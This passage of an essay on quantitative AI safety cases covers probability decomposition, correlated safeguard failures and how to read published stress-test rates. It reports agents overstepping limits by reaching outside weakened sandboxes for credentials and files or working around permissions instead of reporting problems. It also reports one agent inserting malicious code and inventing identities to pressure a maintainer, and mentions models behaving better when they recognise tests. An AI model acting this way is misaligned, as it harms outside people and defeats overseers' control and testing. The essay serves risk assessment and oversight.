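A safety case can also divide the harm into parts that are easier to measure:

P(harm) = P(dangerous situation) × P(failure, given the situation) × P(safeguards fail, given both).

Suppose the agent works on the only copy of some data in 1 of every 1,000 runs, wrongly deletes it in 1 of every 1,000 such runs, and the safeguards then fail 1 time in 100. The data would be lost once in 100 million runs, or once every ten years at 10 million runs a year. A few thousand runs of each part would be enough to estimate these three rates, but a test of that size could not directly measure the combined rate.

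The formula is always correct as long as it includes the word "given". Assessors often know a safeguard's overall failure rate and use it in place of the failure rate when the agent has just done something wrong. The two rates can be very different if the same condition causes both the agent and the safeguard to fail. In the next example, a nearly full disk makes the agent more likely to delete files and also stops backups from finishing.

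| | Disk nearly full | Disk not full | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 1% | 99% | 100% |
| Agent deletes the original data | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.1 in a million |
| Backup has failed | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% |

Multiplying the averages in the last column gives about 7 losses per billion runs, or one every 15 years. The true rate is about 500 per billion, or five losses a year (1% × 1/10,000 × 1/2, plus a negligible amount from the other runs). The product of the averages is about 76 times too small. Both averages are accurate, so measuring them more precisely would not reveal the error, and the million-run test probably would not either.

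Adding more safeguards doesn't remove the problem if, like copies of an agent voting on an answer, they can fail for the same reason.

The company can avoid much of this error by measuring the safeguards under the conditions in which the agent fails. For example, it could fill the disk, have the agent or a tester delete the data, and then try to restore it. But the company has to think of testing with a full disk, and there might be other conditions that make both the agent and the safeguards fail that nobody has considered.

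### Stress tests as conditional rates

Developers and evaluators have published several rates of serious misbehaviour by agents, most of them from tests designed to provoke it. Such a rate is an estimate of the middle term in the formula above, the probability of a failure given a dangerous situation. It is little evidence of how often customers' runs lead to that situation or what the safeguards would then do.

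The 3.1% figure that Pogorelec reported, for scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside, came from Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos 5.2 in a weakened sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic builds this type of evaluation. The model gets a routine task in a deliberately insecure sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but then behaved in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did. A safety case that cites a rate of "sandbox escape" therefore has to specify whether the rate counts reaching outside or misaligned behaviour afterwards.

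To turn 3.1% into a rate for the coding agent, the company would need to know how often its own sandboxes have such a weakness with something useful on the other side. If the agent behaves as Mythos 5.2 did, the company should expect about 31 such events a year if 1 run in 10,000 has these conditions, and about one every three years if 1 run in a million does. The company could estimate how common the conditions are by checking a random sample of its sandboxes, without testing the model.

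These situations have arisen by accident. In the four incidents Anthropic found in its cybersecurity tests, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the open internet. The dangerous situation was as likely as the human error that caused it, and testing the model alone would not have measured that probability.

A stress-test rate is a poor upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary work, even if ordinary work is less tempting. At 3.1%, the limit for 10 million runs would be 310,000 events, which is too high to be useful. The limit might also be wrong, because a model that recognises an artificial scenario may behave better there than in real work.

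Safeguards also change the failure rate. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, made models reach outside the sandbox up to 96% less often. A company that uses the same measures could assume the full 96% reduction only if they work as well on its own tasks as in the most favourable of these tests.

The 1.5% that Mills gives for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from an even more unusual situation, in which the model could not solve the task from inside the sandbox. The company would need to know how often customers set tasks that the agent can't finish with its permissions, and how often the agent then tries to get around those permissions instead of reporting the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 also describes tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production,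 so the last part of the formula has to be measured separately.

### Ten runs out of 122

The most detailed public count comes from the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) cybersecurity tests in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs by seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

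Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, but the models differed a great deal. The intervals below assume that the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

The overall figure of 8% doesn't describe any particular model. It would have been higher if AISI had given Mythos 5 twice as many runs, even if no model had behaved differently.

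The runs were not fully independent either. The 19 separate actions AISI identified came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. That agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created. The intervals therefore understate the uncertainty, and a repeat of the test with isolated agents could give a much lower rate.

Besides allowing internet access, AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the challenge seem impossible to solve within its scope. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. AISI warns that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. For the coding agent's safety case, these runs are best used as evidence that an agent can respond to a difficult task by deceiving strangers. The company should list that as a hazard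 and test for it under its own conditions.

Monitoring of real use is closer to what a safety case needs. Anthropic reports that one group of unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and that the model took these actions to finish the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own. A completion is a single response, and an agent may produce many in one run. With 50 completions per run, a rate of 0.01% could affect up to 0.5% of runs, or 50,000 of the company's 10 million runs. The same monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. To put an upper bound on the rate of such behavior, a reader would need to know how many completions were monitored and how likely the monitors were to notice it.

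### Safety arguments in words

Developers' own safety arguments have much the same structure as a traditional safety case, but usually express the conclusions in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report makes eight numbered claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings. One is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, which corresponds to the claim in a traditional safety case that the list of hazards is complete. The report's limitations section includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes, or that their capabilities or tendencies change suddenly with scale.

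Anthropic supports its claim that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four narrower claims. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and, separately, on the alignment assessment. It judges it "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with training processes designed to produce such misalignment and, separately, on an examination of the training that the models received.

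These words don't specify how the evidence combines. Suppose that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 40%, and that each figure is the probability someone starting at 50% would reach from that piece of evidence alone. If the four pieces of evidence are independent, together they reduce the probability to about 3%, which most people would call very unlikely. If they all depend on the same tests, and those tests miss the same kind of misalignment, the probability might be closer to 20%. A reader can't tell which of these was intended, or whether the words were based on figures at all.

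The System Card for Opus 5.5 likewise rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Where Anthropic does use a number, it is for capability: whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own development. The company reported in September that its internal measures did not show this. A numerical threshold still leaves room for dispute. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes a later decision by Anthropic on the same subject, and cites an estimate by METR that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

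### Whether the numbers help

Mowshowitz calls such risk assessments "a function of vibes". Anthropic gathers a lot of data, finds that the new model is somewhat more capable than the last, and decides whether that crosses a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks this usually leads to good decisions, and tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is still low. But Mowshowitz found it unclear what result would have counted as crossing the threshold for biological weapons. A number chosen in advance would make it harder for a developer to move the threshold after seeing the results.

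*Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* makes a broader case for quantifying risk. It proposes probabilistic risk assessment, in which assessors examine an AI system's capabilities and the areas of society it could affect, describe how harm could occur, and estimate the probability and severity of each scenario. They record their assumptions and include the chance that safeguards fail. The paper argues that tests can only set a lower limit on a model's dangers, because they miss any that take longer than a few weeks to appear or have no precedent, so assessors also need theory and expert judgement.

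This approach makes disagreements easier to resolve. If one assessor expects one loss a year from the coding agent and another expects 50, they can compare their estimates for each part and might find that they disagree only about how often backups fail on a full disk. If both had just written "low", they might never have discovered that they disagreed.

The main objection is that the estimates may be poorly supported. The proposal acknowledges that assessors may judge probabilities inconsistently, particularly for scenarios without precedent, that its predefined categories could narrow their thinking, and that it may miss unforeseen risks. A fault tree with 200 estimated probabilities can produce a total with two decimal places even if it leaves out the most likely cause of a disaster. People who see only the total may trust it more than they would a rating of "low".

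AISI's incident gives some support to both views. AISI had never seen an agent direct social engineering at real people, and wrote that the incident was more severe than it had anticipated. An assessment in June would probably have given this scenario a tiny probability or left it out. But AISI had knowingly accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models, and says that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Even a poor written estimate, if it had a review date, might have prompted AISI to revisit the judgement sooner.

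The objection about unknown failure modes applies much more to totals added up from a list of scenarios than to bounds from testing. Suppose the company's fault tree gives 0.5 irreversible losses a year from all the routes the company has thought of. That meets the target of one, but it assumes that other routes add almost nothing. The test's upper bound of 30 a year doesn't depend on a list of routes, although it does depend on the premises about reviewers, the mix of work and the agent's behaviour. Publishing only the 0.5 gives a false impression of precision. With both figures, a regulator can see that known routes account for little of the risk that testing has not ruled out, and can ask for more clean runs or for a barrier that every route has to pass.
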